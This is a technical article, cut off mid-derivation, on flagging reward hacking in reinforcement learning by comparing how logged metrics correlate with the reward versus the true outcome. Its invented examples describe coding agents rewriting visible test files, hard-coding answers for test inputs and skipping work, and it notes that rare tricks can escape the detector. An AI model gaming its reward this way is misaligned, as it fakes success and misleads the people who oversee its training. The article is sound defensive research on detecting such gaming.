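# Detecting reward hacking by correlating the reward with metrics outside the reward function

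## What is reward hacking, and why can the reward curve not reveal it?

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning, which trains computer systems by trial and error. The system receives a numerical reward for each attempt at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Reward hacking, or gaming, occurs when the system raises its reward in ways that do not serve the reward's intended purpose. One way to look for it is to search the training logs for metrics that are not part of the reward function but correlate more strongly with the reward than with real success at the task.

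### Rewards as stand-ins

The model in training acts as a policy, a rule for choosing an output or action in each situation. In one rollout, the policy attempts one task from start to finish. For example, a language model might answer a question, or work through a programming problem by reading files, running commands and editing code. A scoring procedure then assigns the rollout a reward, R, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make choices that came with an unusually high reward more likely. This cycle often repeats for thousands of steps. The designers' intentions affect the training only through R.

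The reward R is nearly always a stand-in for what its designers want. People who want working software cannot use every program at length before scoring it, so they run tests and reward the share that passes. People who want good written answers often use a judge, a second language model that grades each answer against a list of criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy may exploit latent biases in such a judge, and that this is hard to spot because several biases are often entangled in one behaviour.

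A reward that includes all the right quantities can still go wrong if it weights them badly. Bista's textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a network traffic controller with the reward w₁ × throughput − w₂ × delay − w₃ × energy. If the designers set w₁ too high, the policy can increase throughput and improve the average reward while the worst delays grow past the limit the operator promised its customers. Bista advises keeping the reward, which is a training signal, separate from the metrics that support a claim about how well the system works.

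The most important of those metrics is the outcome, Y, which measures whether the rollout achieved what the designers wanted and is not used in training.

### The formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns under the stand-in, or proxy, and J₂(π) for the average it earns under the true reward. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

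J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The proxy and true reward functions are unhackable if the set of policies contains no pair, π and π′, for which changing from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it gives the robot 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner prefers the second. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, because the one ignored room is never worth more than a rewarded one. This proxy becomes hackable if the robot may also act at random. A policy that cleans the attic on half of all days and does nothing else earns 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that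 cleans only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy again ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two is trivial and gives every policy the same value. They also note the result's limits. For any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, there are unhackable proxies that are neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. And hackability means only that some change of policy would raise the proxy while lowering the true reward; training may never make that change. They call their definition "arguably too strict". Still, the result suggests that a careful choice of reward is unlikely to rule out gaming, so somebody has to check what training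 has produced.

### Two explanations for one curve

The usual tool for that check is the reward curve, a plot of average reward against training step. Suppose the reward is the share of tests passed, and the curve climbs from 0.4 to 0.8. A policy would produce this curve if it had become better at fixing bugs, or if it had started to write programs that recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers, because a pass adds the same amount to R in both cases. Training longer or smoothing the curve does not help, because the reward does not record how the tests were passed.

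The same holds when the reward comes from a learned model. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that genuine and exploitative answers can both earn a high score, so its detector reads the reward model's internal activations instead of relying on the score. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a model that cheats in simulated coding tasks "simply posts a higher score".

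Reward hacking becomes visible when the reward is compared with a metric that training does not optimise. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was trained against a proxy evaluator and its solutions were scored separately by a "gold" evaluator that was not used in training. The proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86, so the run would have looked successful throughout to anyone who saw only that curve. The gold pass rate rose to 0.49 near step 100, then collapsed to 0.12. Part of this decline came before sustained hacking began around step 164, as a growing share of solutions passed the proxy without hacking but only partly met the gold standard.

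Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training on one or a few processors, describes a smaller case involving an agent that answers questions by searching a collection of texts. Its reward was the sum of five terms, one for correctness, one for grounding the answer in the retrieved text, and three penalties for excessive tool use, repeated searches and malformed commands. Each term counted whether or not the answer was right. By step 1,000 the training reward was about 0.50, while the share of held-out questions that the agent answered exactly right had dropped from about 26.8% to 19.9%. Later the outputs grew so long that the system cut them off. Verma doubled the length limit, but the collapse came back. The case illustrates the problem well but is weak evidence of how often it happens. Verma calculates that, given the run-to-run variation in these experiments,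 it takes about 16 runs of each configuration to establish a difference of five percentage points between two of them.

How often reward hacking happens is an open question, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) cites work in which hacking alone solved some of the main benchmarks almost perfectly, and adds that the field still cannot measure the behaviour well across models and tasks. It therefore plants hacks in test environments so that a program can tell with certainty when a model uses one. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model with 35 billion parameters, describes an audit of 4,352 complete rollouts that confirmed hacking in only four. All four were attempts at the same task, and the report attributes them more to defects in task data and evaluation infrastructure than to any strategy on the model's part. The audited pipeline already had guardrails,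 such as isolated workspaces and restricted access to tools, so the low count does not carry over to an unguarded one. Hacking in fewer than one in a thousand rollouts would not visibly move a reward curve.

### The log table

A second measurement needs somewhere to live. The natural place is a table with one row for each rollout, which most training teams can produce from records they already keep. Verma recommends writing one line per rollout and lists the fields worth keeping. Arranged by their use in detecting reward hacking, and with a few further examples, the columns fall into these groups:

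| Columns | Examples | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | run, training step, prompt, dataset | comparing rollouts of the same task or the same stage of training |
| Reward | total reward, and each term separately | R, and the terms the designers chose to reward |
| Outcome | hidden tests passed, exact match with a reference answer, a human rating | Y, blank where nobody measured it |
| Unrewarded metrics | length, number of tool calls, files edited, running time, parsing errors | the candidates for a sign of gaming |
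| Versions | version of the reward code, version of the parser | re-scoring old rollouts after the code changes |

An unrewarded metric, m, is any logged quantity that does not appear in the reward function. A declared term is a quantity that the designers deliberately included in the reward. The same quantity can be a declared term in one run and an unrewarded metric in another. The reward for Verma's search agent included a penalty based on the number of tool calls, so that number was a declared term there, but it would be an unrewarded metric in a run that rewarded only correct answers. Whether a measure can serve as an outcome also depends on the run. Verma lists two measures under "task truth": exact match, and F1, which scores the word overlap between an answer and the reference. F1 was the correctness term in the search agent's reward, so of the two, only exact match could serve as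 an outcome for that run.

Some of the data takes extra work to collect. In Verma's training software, the reward function often received only the text of the rollout and the reference answer, so Verma had to parse the transcript to recover the tool calls and retrieved passages. Logging everything also takes a lot of storage, so Verma keeps full records for evaluation runs and only a sample for training runs.

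### Correlation, with five rollouts

Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two quantities move together. It is near 1 if rollouts that are high in one tend to be high in the other in steady proportion, near −1 if high values of one go with low values of the other, and near 0 if there is no straight-line relation. Take five imaginary rollouts of a coding agent, with a reward equal to the share of visible tests passed and an outcome equal to the share of hidden tests passed:

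| Rollout | Edits to test files (m) | Visible tests passed (R) | Hidden tests passed (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The averages are 2 edits for m, 0.6 for R and 0.4 for Y. Correlating m with R involves subtracting each column's average from its entries, multiplying the two differences in each row, and adding up the products: 0.6 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.7. The sums of squared differences are 10 for m and 0.34 for R, so dividing 1.7 by √(10 × 0.34) ≈ 1.84 gives a correlation of 0.92. For m and Y, the products add up to 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0, so the correlation is zero. More edits to test files went with a higher reward but had no linear relation to whether the program worked.

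This is Pearson's correlation, the most common kind. *ODIN* (2024), a paper on reducing the hacking of learned rewards, reports it alongside two measures that use only the order of the values, so a few extreme rollouts affect them less. One of these, Spearman's rank correlation, is 0.90 for m and R in the example. The example's five rows are far too few to support a conclusion.

### What the standing query asks

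The query repeats this calculation during training for every unrewarded metric in the table and lists those that move more closely with the reward than with the outcome. In the example, it would list edits to test files. Each listed metric is a flag, a possible sign of gaming that a person or a further test still has to confirm. Nobody has to guess in advance which trick the policy will find, as long as the trick affects some metric in the table.

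No earlier publication appears to describe the whole query, which combines older practices. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), early diagnosis often targeted single, highly visible artefacts. Answer length is the familiar example. Verma recommends a dashboard that compares the reward with things it should not be able to affect, including length, sudden spikes in particular keywords, and the gap between a reward model's scores and human ratings. *Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking in terms of a correlation between proxy and true reward that breaks down under optimisation.

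The closest precedent is a short program in Bista's textbook, a "reward–metric correlation audit", which computes the correlation between the reward and each of several task metrics across evaluation episodes. Bista treats a low or unstable correlation as a warning, but adds that a high one is no guarantee, since it may hold in normal conditions and fail under stress. The audit's metrics are things the designers care about, such as delay and lost data, and the concern is that the reward has stopped tracking them. The standing query also covers quantities that nobody set out to improve, where the concern is that the reward tracks them too closely. A correlation between the reward and one of these quantities is hard to interpret without also looking at the outcome. For example, the number of files an agent reads before its first edit may rise with the reward simply because thorough work succeeds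 more often.

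## What does the query compute?

For each unrewarded metric m, the query computes the metric's correlation with the reward, r(m,R), and its correlation with the outcome, r(m,Y). The correlation gap is r(m,R) − r(m,Y). The other steps identify which gaps are too large to be chance, and which of those are large enough to be worth investigating.

### The steps

The query runs on the log table every few training steps, as follows.

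1. Select a recent window, such as the last ten training steps, and keep the rollouts that have both a reward and an outcome.
2. Centre every column by subtracting, from each value, the average for rollouts of the same prompt at the same training step. This stops differences between easy and hard tasks, or between early and late training, from passing for a link between m and R.
3. For each metric, compute r(m,R), r(m,Y) and r(R,Y) on the same rows.
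4. If r(m,R) is negative, reverse the sign of the metric. Then compute the gap.
5. Test whether the gap differs from zero, using a test for correlations that share data.
6. Correct the results for the number of metrics.
7. Drop every metric whose gap, or whose correlation with the reward, is below a chosen minimum, here 0.10.
8. Sort the remaining metrics by gap, largest first, and report them as flags.

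A database can do the first three steps. The PostgreSQL query below requires a long version of the log table, with one row for each combination of rollout and metric.

```sql
WITH recent AS (
  SELECT prompt_id, step, metric, m, r, y
  FROM rollout_metrics
  WHERE step > :last_step - :window
    AND m IS NOT NULL AND r IS NOT NULL AND y IS NOT NULL
), centred AS (
  SELECT metric, prompt_id, step,
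         m - AVG(m) OVER g AS m,
         r - AVG(r) OVER g AS r,
         y - AVG(y) OVER g AS y,
         COUNT(*) OVER g AS group_size
  FROM recent
  WINDOW g AS (PARTITION BY metric, prompt_id, step)
)
SELECT metric,
       COUNT(*) AS n,
       COUNT(DISTINCT (prompt_id, step)) AS n_groups,
       CORR(m, r) AS r_mr, CORR(m, y) AS r_my, CORR(r, y) AS r_ry
FROM centred
WHERE group_size > 1
GROUP BY metric;
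```

A short script can do the rest:

```
for each metric:
    s   = sign(r_mr)
    gap = s * (r_mr - r_my)
    p   = two-sided p-value of the test for dependent correlations
keep the metrics that pass false-discovery control at 5%
keep those with gap >= 0.10 and |r_mr| >= 0.10
sort by gap, largest first
```

The centring in step 2 resembles a step in some training algorithms. GRPO, a common method for language models, samples a group of rollouts for each prompt and computes advantages within the group (*Audit Where Hacks Pay*, 2026). A rollout's advantage measures how much better it scored than the others in its group. The centred reward is therefore close to the signal the policy learns from.

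Step 3 uses the same rows for both correlations because teams often measure the outcome for only some rollouts. If r(m,R) came from 20,000 rollouts and r(m,Y) from the 2,000 that human raters had seen, a difference between them might only reflect how the team chose those 2,000.

The steps use only data already in the log. Verma points out that stored rollouts let a team ask new questions about old runs, so when someone thinks of a new metric, the team can run the query on past windows without new training.

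### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. As in the earlier example with five rollouts, a coding agent's reward is the share of visible tests it passes, and its outcome is the share of hidden tests it passes. The window contains 2,000 rollouts from one training step, eight for each of 250 prompts. After centring, the correlation between reward and outcome, r(R,Y), is 0.60. The team logs 20 unrewarded metrics, and the table shows four of them.

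| Metric | r(m,R) | r(m,Y) | Gap | Test statistic Z | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to test files | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 20.8 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| Running time | −0.35 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 12.9 | 0.21 to 0.29 |
| Files read | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.02 | −1.1 | −0.06 to 0.02 |
| Comment density | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 3.0 | 0.02 to 0.10 |

The query flags running time and edits to test files. The gap and Z for running time are positive because the query reverses that metric's sign, so they measure how closely shorter running times follow the reward. The gap for comment density, the share of lines that are comments, is very unlikely to be due to chance but is too small to report.

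### Why the two correlations need their own test

When each correlation is tested separately, finding that r(m,R) is significant and r(m,Y) is not doesn't show that the two differ, so it isn't enough to flag a metric. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) call this inference a fallacy in *cocor*, which describes a software package for comparing correlations. García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, gives an example from a study of 73 programming students. Grades correlated significantly with the ratio of two finger lengths on the right hand (−0.22) but not on the left (−0.13). A direct test of the difference gives p = 0.46, so the data offer no reason to think that the two correlations differ.

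The direct test has to account for the dependence between the two correlations. Both use the same values of m from the same rollouts, and R and Y are themselves correlated. If the window happens to include a few rollouts with many edits and high scores on both sets of tests, r(m,R) and r(m,Y) rise together. The shared part of the random error cancels in the difference.

Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin (1992), in *Comparing Correlated Correlation Coefficients*, give a simple test for this case. It first puts each correlation through Fisher's transformation,

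z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

which makes its random error close to normally distributed. Writing z₁ for the transformed r(m,R), z₂ for the transformed r(m,Y), and N for the number of rollouts, the test statistic is

Z = (z₁ − z₂) × √[(N − 3) / (2(1 − r(R,Y))h)],

where

h = (1 − f r̄²) / (1 − r̄²),
f = (1 − r(R,Y)) / (2(1 − r̄²)), or 1 if this comes out larger than 1,
r̄² = [r(m,R)² + r(m,Y)²] / 2.

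If the two true correlations are equal, Z approximately follows the standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 has a probability of about 5%. The factor 1 − r(R,Y) reflects the shared error. The more strongly the reward and the outcome correlate, the more of this error cancels, and the larger Z becomes for the same difference between the two correlations.

For edits to test files, z₁ = 0.485, z₂ = 0.050 and r̄² = 0.1025. This gives f = 0.223 and h = 1.089, and so

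Z = 0.435 × √[1,997 / (2 × 0.40 × 1.089)] ≈ 20.8.

A test for two separate samples would give only 13.7. For comment density, it would give 1.9 instead of 3.0 and so miss a statistically clear difference.

Anyone who writes code for the test can check it against the worked example in Meng and colleagues. Among 15 people who ran psychology experiments, a professional manner correlated 0.63 with the tendency to get the results they had been led to expect. Friendliness correlated −0.03 with that tendency and −0.19 with a professional manner. The code should return Z = 1.68. With only 15 people, even a difference of 0.66 between two correlations is barely significant, and only on a one-sided test (p = 0.047).

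The choice among the better tests makes little difference here. García-Pérez compared ten tests by simulation, drawing 500,000 samples for each combination of correlations and sample size. Five were dependable when the data are normally distributed, including the test by Meng and colleagues and one that James Steiger published in 1980. Steiger's test gives 21.2, 13.0, −1.1 and 3.0 for the four metrics. A web page, *Calculation for the Test of the Difference* (2013), runs a test based on Steiger's equations, using the three correlations and the sample size as inputs.

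Some teams have several outcome measures, such as hidden tests and a human rating. Meng and colleagues extend their test to such cases by weighting each transformed correlation, with weights that sum to zero. Weights of 2 for the reward and −1 for each of two outcomes would test whether a metric correlates more strongly with the reward than it does, on average, with the two outcomes.

### Correcting for the number of metrics

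With 20 metrics and a 5% threshold, the query would raise one false alarm per run on average even if no metric had a real gap. A team that ran it every day would soon stop reading the results.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of metrics. With 20 metrics, each p-value must be below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, which limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. False-discovery control is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the metrics that pass. This suits a list of candidates that somebody will check, since one false lead among twenty adds little work.

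The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k where the p-value is at most 0.05 × k / K, and passes every metric up to that position. In the example, running time and edits to test files have p-values that are practically zero. Comment density comes third with p = 0.0027, assuming none of the 16 metrics left out of the table has a smaller p-value. The limit for third place is 0.05 × 3 / 20 = 0.0075, so comment density passes, although it would fail the Bonferroni correction.

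The procedure's guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. Logged metrics, such as edits to test files and total lines changed, are often related. The guarantee of a stricter variant, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, holds under any form of dependence. With 20 metrics, this variant divides the limits by about 3.6, and comment density would no longer pass its limit.

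The query corrects for the number of tests because the people who read its results see only the metrics that passed, and they need to know how many of those are likely to be false alarms. García-Pérez argues against correcting when each test supports a separate claim about one pair of correlations, because the number of other tests does not weaken that claim. This is reasonable for someone who had one metric in mind from the start. The correction covers only one run of the query, so false alarms still build up over weeks of training. Requiring a metric to pass in two successive, non-overlapping windows would remove many of them.

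### Resampling by prompt

The formula for Z assumes that rollouts are independent, but rollouts of the same prompt share the same bug and tests. If a test file is easy to tamper with, it is easy to tamper with in all eight rollouts. Centring removes differences between the prompts' averages, but a metric may still correlate strongly with the reward in a few prompts and not at all in the others. In the Occamy-1.0 audit, all four confirmed cases of hacking were attempts at the same task.

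A bootstrap takes this into account. In the example, it would draw 250 prompts at random from the 250 in the window, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It would include all the rollouts of each prompt it draws, recompute the gap on the new sample, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting gaps form an interval. Bista gives code that does this for a comparison of two algorithms. It resamples the differences between their scores on the same random seeds, which keeps each pair together. Here, all the rollouts of a prompt should stay together, even when they come from several training steps in the window, which the centring treats separately.

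If ten prompts with badly protected tests produced the whole gap, the result of each draw would depend on how many of those ten it included, and the interval would be wide. Resampling individual rollouts would understate this uncertainty because it would count the 80 rollouts of those ten prompts as 80 separate pieces of evidence.

Centring also reduces the number of independent rows from 2,000 to about 1,750, because the eight centred values in each group add up to zero and any seven of them determine the eighth. Replacing N − 3 in the formula with N − G − 2, where G is the number of groups, corrects for this. The correction lowers Z from 20.8 to 19.5 for edits to test files and from 3.0 to 2.8 for comment density. The p-value for comment density rises to 0.005, which is still within the Benjamini–Hochberg limit.

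### Significant but too small to matter

With enough rollouts, almost any gap becomes statistically significant. When r(R,Y) = 0.60 and both correlations with m are small, a gap of about 0.04 reaches the 5% level with 2,000 rollouts, and a gap of about 0.012 reaches it with 20,000. Coding style, answer length and running time are all slightly related to how tests score a program, so an unfiltered list would grow with the amount of data. Bista notes that when comparing algorithms, a tiny but statistically significant improvement may have no practical relevance, and recommends reporting effect sizes and intervals as well as p-values.

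Comment density is a metric of this kind. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that a linear relationship with the other explains. For comment density and the reward, this is 0.06², or 0.4%, compared with 20% for edits to test files. A policy that was gaming its reward through comments would show a much stronger correlation, unless it still did so rarely. The minimum of 0.10 excludes this metric. That minimum is a judgement, and a team can set it by running the query on a period of training it has already checked by hand and seeing how large the harmless gaps are.

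The minimum can apply to the measured gap or, more cautiously, to the lower end of its interval. Running time and edits to test files pass this stricter version too, since their intervals start at 0.21 and 0.36. The whole interval for comment density lies below 0.10. The stricter version also avoids a technical fault in the simpler one. The guarantee from false-discovery control covers the full list of metrics that pass, and it no longer strictly holds after some of them are removed on other grounds. The intervals in the example come from a method by Guang Yong Zou, which García-Pérez counts among the five dependable ones. The software by Diedenhofen and Musch can use Zou's method to test whether a difference exceeds a chosen threshold.

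### The correlation gap and the partial correlation

A partial correlation offers another way to compare the reward with the outcome. It is the correlation between m and R that remains after holding Y fixed:

r(m,R | Y) = [r(m,R) − r(m,Y) r(R,Y)] / √[(1 − r(m,Y)²)(1 − r(R,Y)²)].

The same number comes from predicting m from Y with a straight line, predicting R from Y in the same way, and correlating the errors of the two predictions. The example gives these values:

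| Metric | Correlation gap | Partial correlation of m and R given Y |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to test files | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Running time | 0.25 | −0.36 |
| Files read | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Comment density | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The two measures agree on every metric except files read, which has no gap but does have a partial correlation of 0.14. That correlation is above the minimum of 0.10 and, with 2,000 rollouts, more than six standard errors from zero.

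The two measures differ because they compare r(m,R) with different values. The gap is zero when r(m,R) equals r(m,Y), which is 0.32 for the number of files read. The partial correlation is zero when r(m,R) equals r(m,Y) × r(R,Y), here 0.32 × 0.60 = 0.19. This is the correlation the number of files read would have with the reward if the two were related only through the outcome. The actual correlation is 0.30, which is below 0.32 but above 0.19.

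The gap therefore measures whether a metric follows the reward more closely than it follows success. The partial correlation measures whether the metric still predicts the reward among equally successful rollouts. Agents that read more files do better on both the hidden and the visible tests, to about the same degree, so the gap is too small to be suspicious. But among agents with the same hidden-test score, those that read more files still tend to pass more visible tests. This could be a sign of gaming, for instance if some of the files were the visible tests. It could also mean that the hidden tests measure success imperfectly, so that agents with the same score still differ in how successful they were.

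The gap is a stricter test than the partial correlation. If r(R,Y) is between 0 and 1, and the metric is signed so that r(m,R) is positive, then a positive gap implies a positive partial correlation, but not the reverse. With any imperfect outcome measure, even an ordinary sign of good work will have a positive partial correlation, so the query uses the gap to raise flags.

The partial correlation is still worth reporting alongside the gap, because the gap can miss a trick that capable rollouts use. Suppose programs with special cases for particular inputs tend to come from agents that also fix the bug. A count of special cases might then correlate 0.50 with the reward and 0.45 with the outcome. The gap is only 0.05, but the partial correlation is 0.32, which is a good reason to read some of those programs.

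### Negative correlations

Some forms of gaming lower a metric. For example, an agent that skips the slow part of a task finishes sooner, so running time falls as the reward rises. The query can handle this by reversing the metric's sign, though a shorter running time may also be a harmless side effect of a penalty that the designers declared. Because the sign depends on the data, the p-value should be two-sided.

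The comparison should use the signs of the two correlations as well as their sizes. A metric that correlates 0.30 with the reward and −0.30 with the outcome is associated with higher scores and worse work, which is about the clearest evidence of gaming the log can provide. The signed difference is 0.60, but the difference in size is zero. In an example from García-Pérez with 100 observations and correlations of −0.22 and 0.17, the test that uses the signs gives p = 0.018, while the test that ignores them gives p = 0.66.

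When r(m,R) is close to zero, however, its sign is a matter of chance. A metric that correlates 0.01 with the reward and −0.40 with the outcome has a gap of 0.41, but if the first correlation were −0.01, the gap would be −0.39. Such a metric may well measure something harmful, but the reward is not causing it, so step 7 also requires a minimum correlation with the reward.

### Skewed metrics

Many logged metrics are highly skewed. Most rollouts never touch a test file, but a few edit dozens, and most finish in a minute, but a few run until the system stops them. A handful of extreme rollouts can then determine Pearson's correlation and make its significance test unreliable. In García-Pérez's simulations, strongly skewed data pushed the false alarm rate far from the intended 5%. The problem grew with sample size, so using a longer window doesn't fix it.

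Rank correlation reduces the problem. The query can rank the eight rollouts of each prompt from lowest to highest on m, R and Y, giving tied values their average rank, and then centre and correlate the ranks. The interval should come from resampling by prompt, because the formula for Z was not designed for ranks. If most counts are zero, many rollouts will tie, and the ranks will mainly separate rollouts with edits from those without, which is often the distinction that matters.

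García-Pérez warns that changing the type of correlation may change the research question. A rank correlation measures whether more of m goes with more reward, but not whether a very large m goes with a very large reward. If three rollouts in a thousand found an exploit that multiplied their reward, the rank correlation would barely change. Computing both correlations takes little compute, and when a metric has a gap in Pearson's correlation but none in the rank correlation, the few extreme rollouts behind the difference are usually quick to read.

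### Outcomes that are pass or fail

Pearson's formula also works when Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, but a binary outcome cannot correlate as strongly with a continuous metric as a graded outcome can, which may produce a gap where there is no gaming. Suppose that the reward measures the quality of a program exactly and that the best 10% of programs pass. If a metric correlates 0.40 with quality and both are normally distributed, then r(m,R) = 0.40 but r(m,Y) is only about 0.23. This gap of 0.17 would raise a flag.

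The same thing can happen whenever R and Y have distributions of different shapes. García-Pérez cites a case in which the shapes of the distributions alone limited one correlation to between −0.64 and 0.86, while another could range from −0.93 to almost 1. The simplest fix is to give the reward and the outcome distributions of the same shape before centring. If 10% of rollouts pass on the outcome, the query can also count the top 10% by reward as passes and compare the two pass-or-fail columns. A graded version of the outcome, such as the share of hidden tests passed, is better if one exists.

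### How long should the window be?

A long window contains more rollouts and can detect smaller gaps, but it takes longer to react. For small correlations, the number of independent rollouts needed to detect a true gap of size g in four windows out of five, at the 5% level, is roughly

N ≈ 7.85 × 2(1 − r(R,Y)) / g².

When the correlation between the reward and the outcome, r(R,Y), is 0.60, detecting a gap of 0.10 takes about 630 rollouts and detecting a gap of 0.05 takes about 2,500. If r(R,Y) is only 0.20, detecting a gap of 0.10 takes about 1,260. Correcting for 20 metrics raises the 630 to about 1,200 when only one of them has a real gap. A team that measured the outcome for 200 rollouts per training step would collect 1,200 in six steps.

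A long window delays detection because it mixes the new behaviour with the old. Suppose the policy suddenly learns to edit test files, and the gap is 0.40 in every later step. When a quarter of the window comes from after the change, the gap over the whole window is about 0.10, the minimum for a flag. A 40-step window reaches this point after ten steps, and a ten-step window after three. The real delay may be shorter, because the newer rollouts get more weight if the metric barely varied before the change and varies a lot afterwards.

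Few published examples give a window length. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes a related detector that correlates the training reward with the true reward over the last 50 time steps. It raises an alarm when the correlation falls more than 0.5 below the level expected from early training. A window this short needs a high threshold because, even with 50 independent readings and no true correlation, the measured correlation would often be as far as 0.28 from zero, and readings from successive time steps are usually not independent.

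An empty list from a short window is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Bista notes that a non-significant result with a wide interval may mean too little data rather than no difference. One solution is to run the query on both a short window, which catches strong effects quickly, and a long window, which catches weaker effects later, and to include the p-values from both in the same correction.

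## Why does a metric that follows the reward but not the outcome point to gaming?

Training makes high-reward rollouts more common, along with any traits that tend to accompany a high reward. If long answers score well, answers get longer. A metric's correlation with the reward therefore predicts whether training will raise or lower that metric, and its correlation with the outcome helps to show whether better work would have produced the same change.

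### From correlation to drift

A common objective for training language models is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Write π₀(x) for the probability that the starting policy produces rollout x, and π(x) for the probability under the new policy. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π, π₀), which is the average of ln[π(x)/π₀(x)] over the new policy's rollouts. Training then maximises

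E[R] − (1/β) KL(π, π₀),

where E is an average over the new policy's rollouts and a larger β means a weaker penalty. The best possible policy is

πᵦ(x) = π₀(x) exp(βR(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This follows from rewriting the objective as (1/β)[ln Z − KL(π, πᵦ)]. Only the divergence depends on π, and it is smallest, at zero, when π equals πᵦ. Optimisation thus reweights the starting policy's rollouts in proportion to exp(βR).

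The average of a metric under this policy is the sum of π₀(x) m(x) exp(βR(x)) over all rollouts, divided by Z. Differentiating the sum with respect to β gives the average of mR, and differentiating Z subtracts the product of the two averages:

dEᵦ[m]/dβ = Eᵦ[mR] − Eᵦ[m] Eᵦ[R] = Covᵦ(m, R).

The right-hand side is the covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of m and R. Applied to the reward, the same identity gives the variance of R, so the average reward rises as long as rollouts differ in reward. Dividing the first derivative by the second shows that when the average reward rises by a small fraction of its standard deviation, the average of m changes by r(m,R) times that fraction of m's standard deviation. In this sense, the query's list forecasts which metrics training will move next.

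The identity also explains why the query centres each column by prompt. Training changes how the policy answers a prompt but not how often the prompt comes up, so the drift over a whole dataset depends on the covariances within prompts.

### A worked case

Suppose that a coding agent produces three kinds of rollout on one task. The figures are invented.

| Kind of rollout | Share at the start | Edits to test files (m) | R | Y |
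|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the bug in place | 60% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fixes the bug | 30% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rewrites the visible tests | 10% | 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The agent averages 0.4 edits and a reward of 0.46. The average of mR is 0.1 × 4 × 1.0 = 0.4, so the covariance is 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.46 = 0.216. Raising β from 0 to 0.1 should add about 0.0216 edits, and the exact reweighting adds 0.0220. Larger values of β give the following averages:

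| β | Edits to test files | Reward | Outcome | r(R,Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.54 | 0.82 | 0.51 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 2.84 | 0.94 | 0.37 | −0.95 |
| 20 | 3.79 | 0.99 | 0.23 | −1.00 |

The reward rises throughout, while the outcome improves until just before β = 4 and then falls below its starting value. By the identity, the outcome's derivative is its covariance with the reward, so the outcome stops improving exactly when r(R,Y) reaches zero.

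At the start, r(R,Y) is 0.69, which is respectable for a proxy. But edits to test files already correlate 0.56 with the reward and −0.22 with the outcome, a gap of 0.78, so the query would flag them before the outcome began to fall.

### How real training departs from the formula

Real training takes a limited number of noisy steps and rarely reaches the optimum, and some runs use a weak penalty or none. A small step still favours rollouts that scored above average, so the covariance remains a reasonable guide to whether the metric will rise or fall, but a less reliable guide to how fast.

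A neural network also cannot adjust the probability of each rollout separately, so an update that makes one behaviour more likely may do the same for similar behaviours. This can change a metric that had no covariance with the reward, and the logged correlations would not have predicted the change.

Even for exact reweighting, the forecast is reliable only near the starting policy. A straight line from the start of the example predicts 1.26 edits at β = 4, but the actual figure is 1.54 because the covariance grows as test-rewriting becomes more common. The query is therefore worth repeating on the current policy as training proceeds. A rare trick also contributes little covariance at first. If only one rollout in a thousand rewrote the tests, and the other two kinds stayed in the same two-to-one ratio, the correlation between edits and reward would start at about 0.07, too low to be flagged.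 Reweighting can never produce a trick that the starting policy has no chance of trying, though real training sometimes finds one through generalisation.

### What the outcome adds

Drift alone is no evidence of gaming, since good habits drift too. The outcome makes it possible to split the forecast into two parts:

r(m,R) = r(R,Y) × r(m,Y) + remainder.

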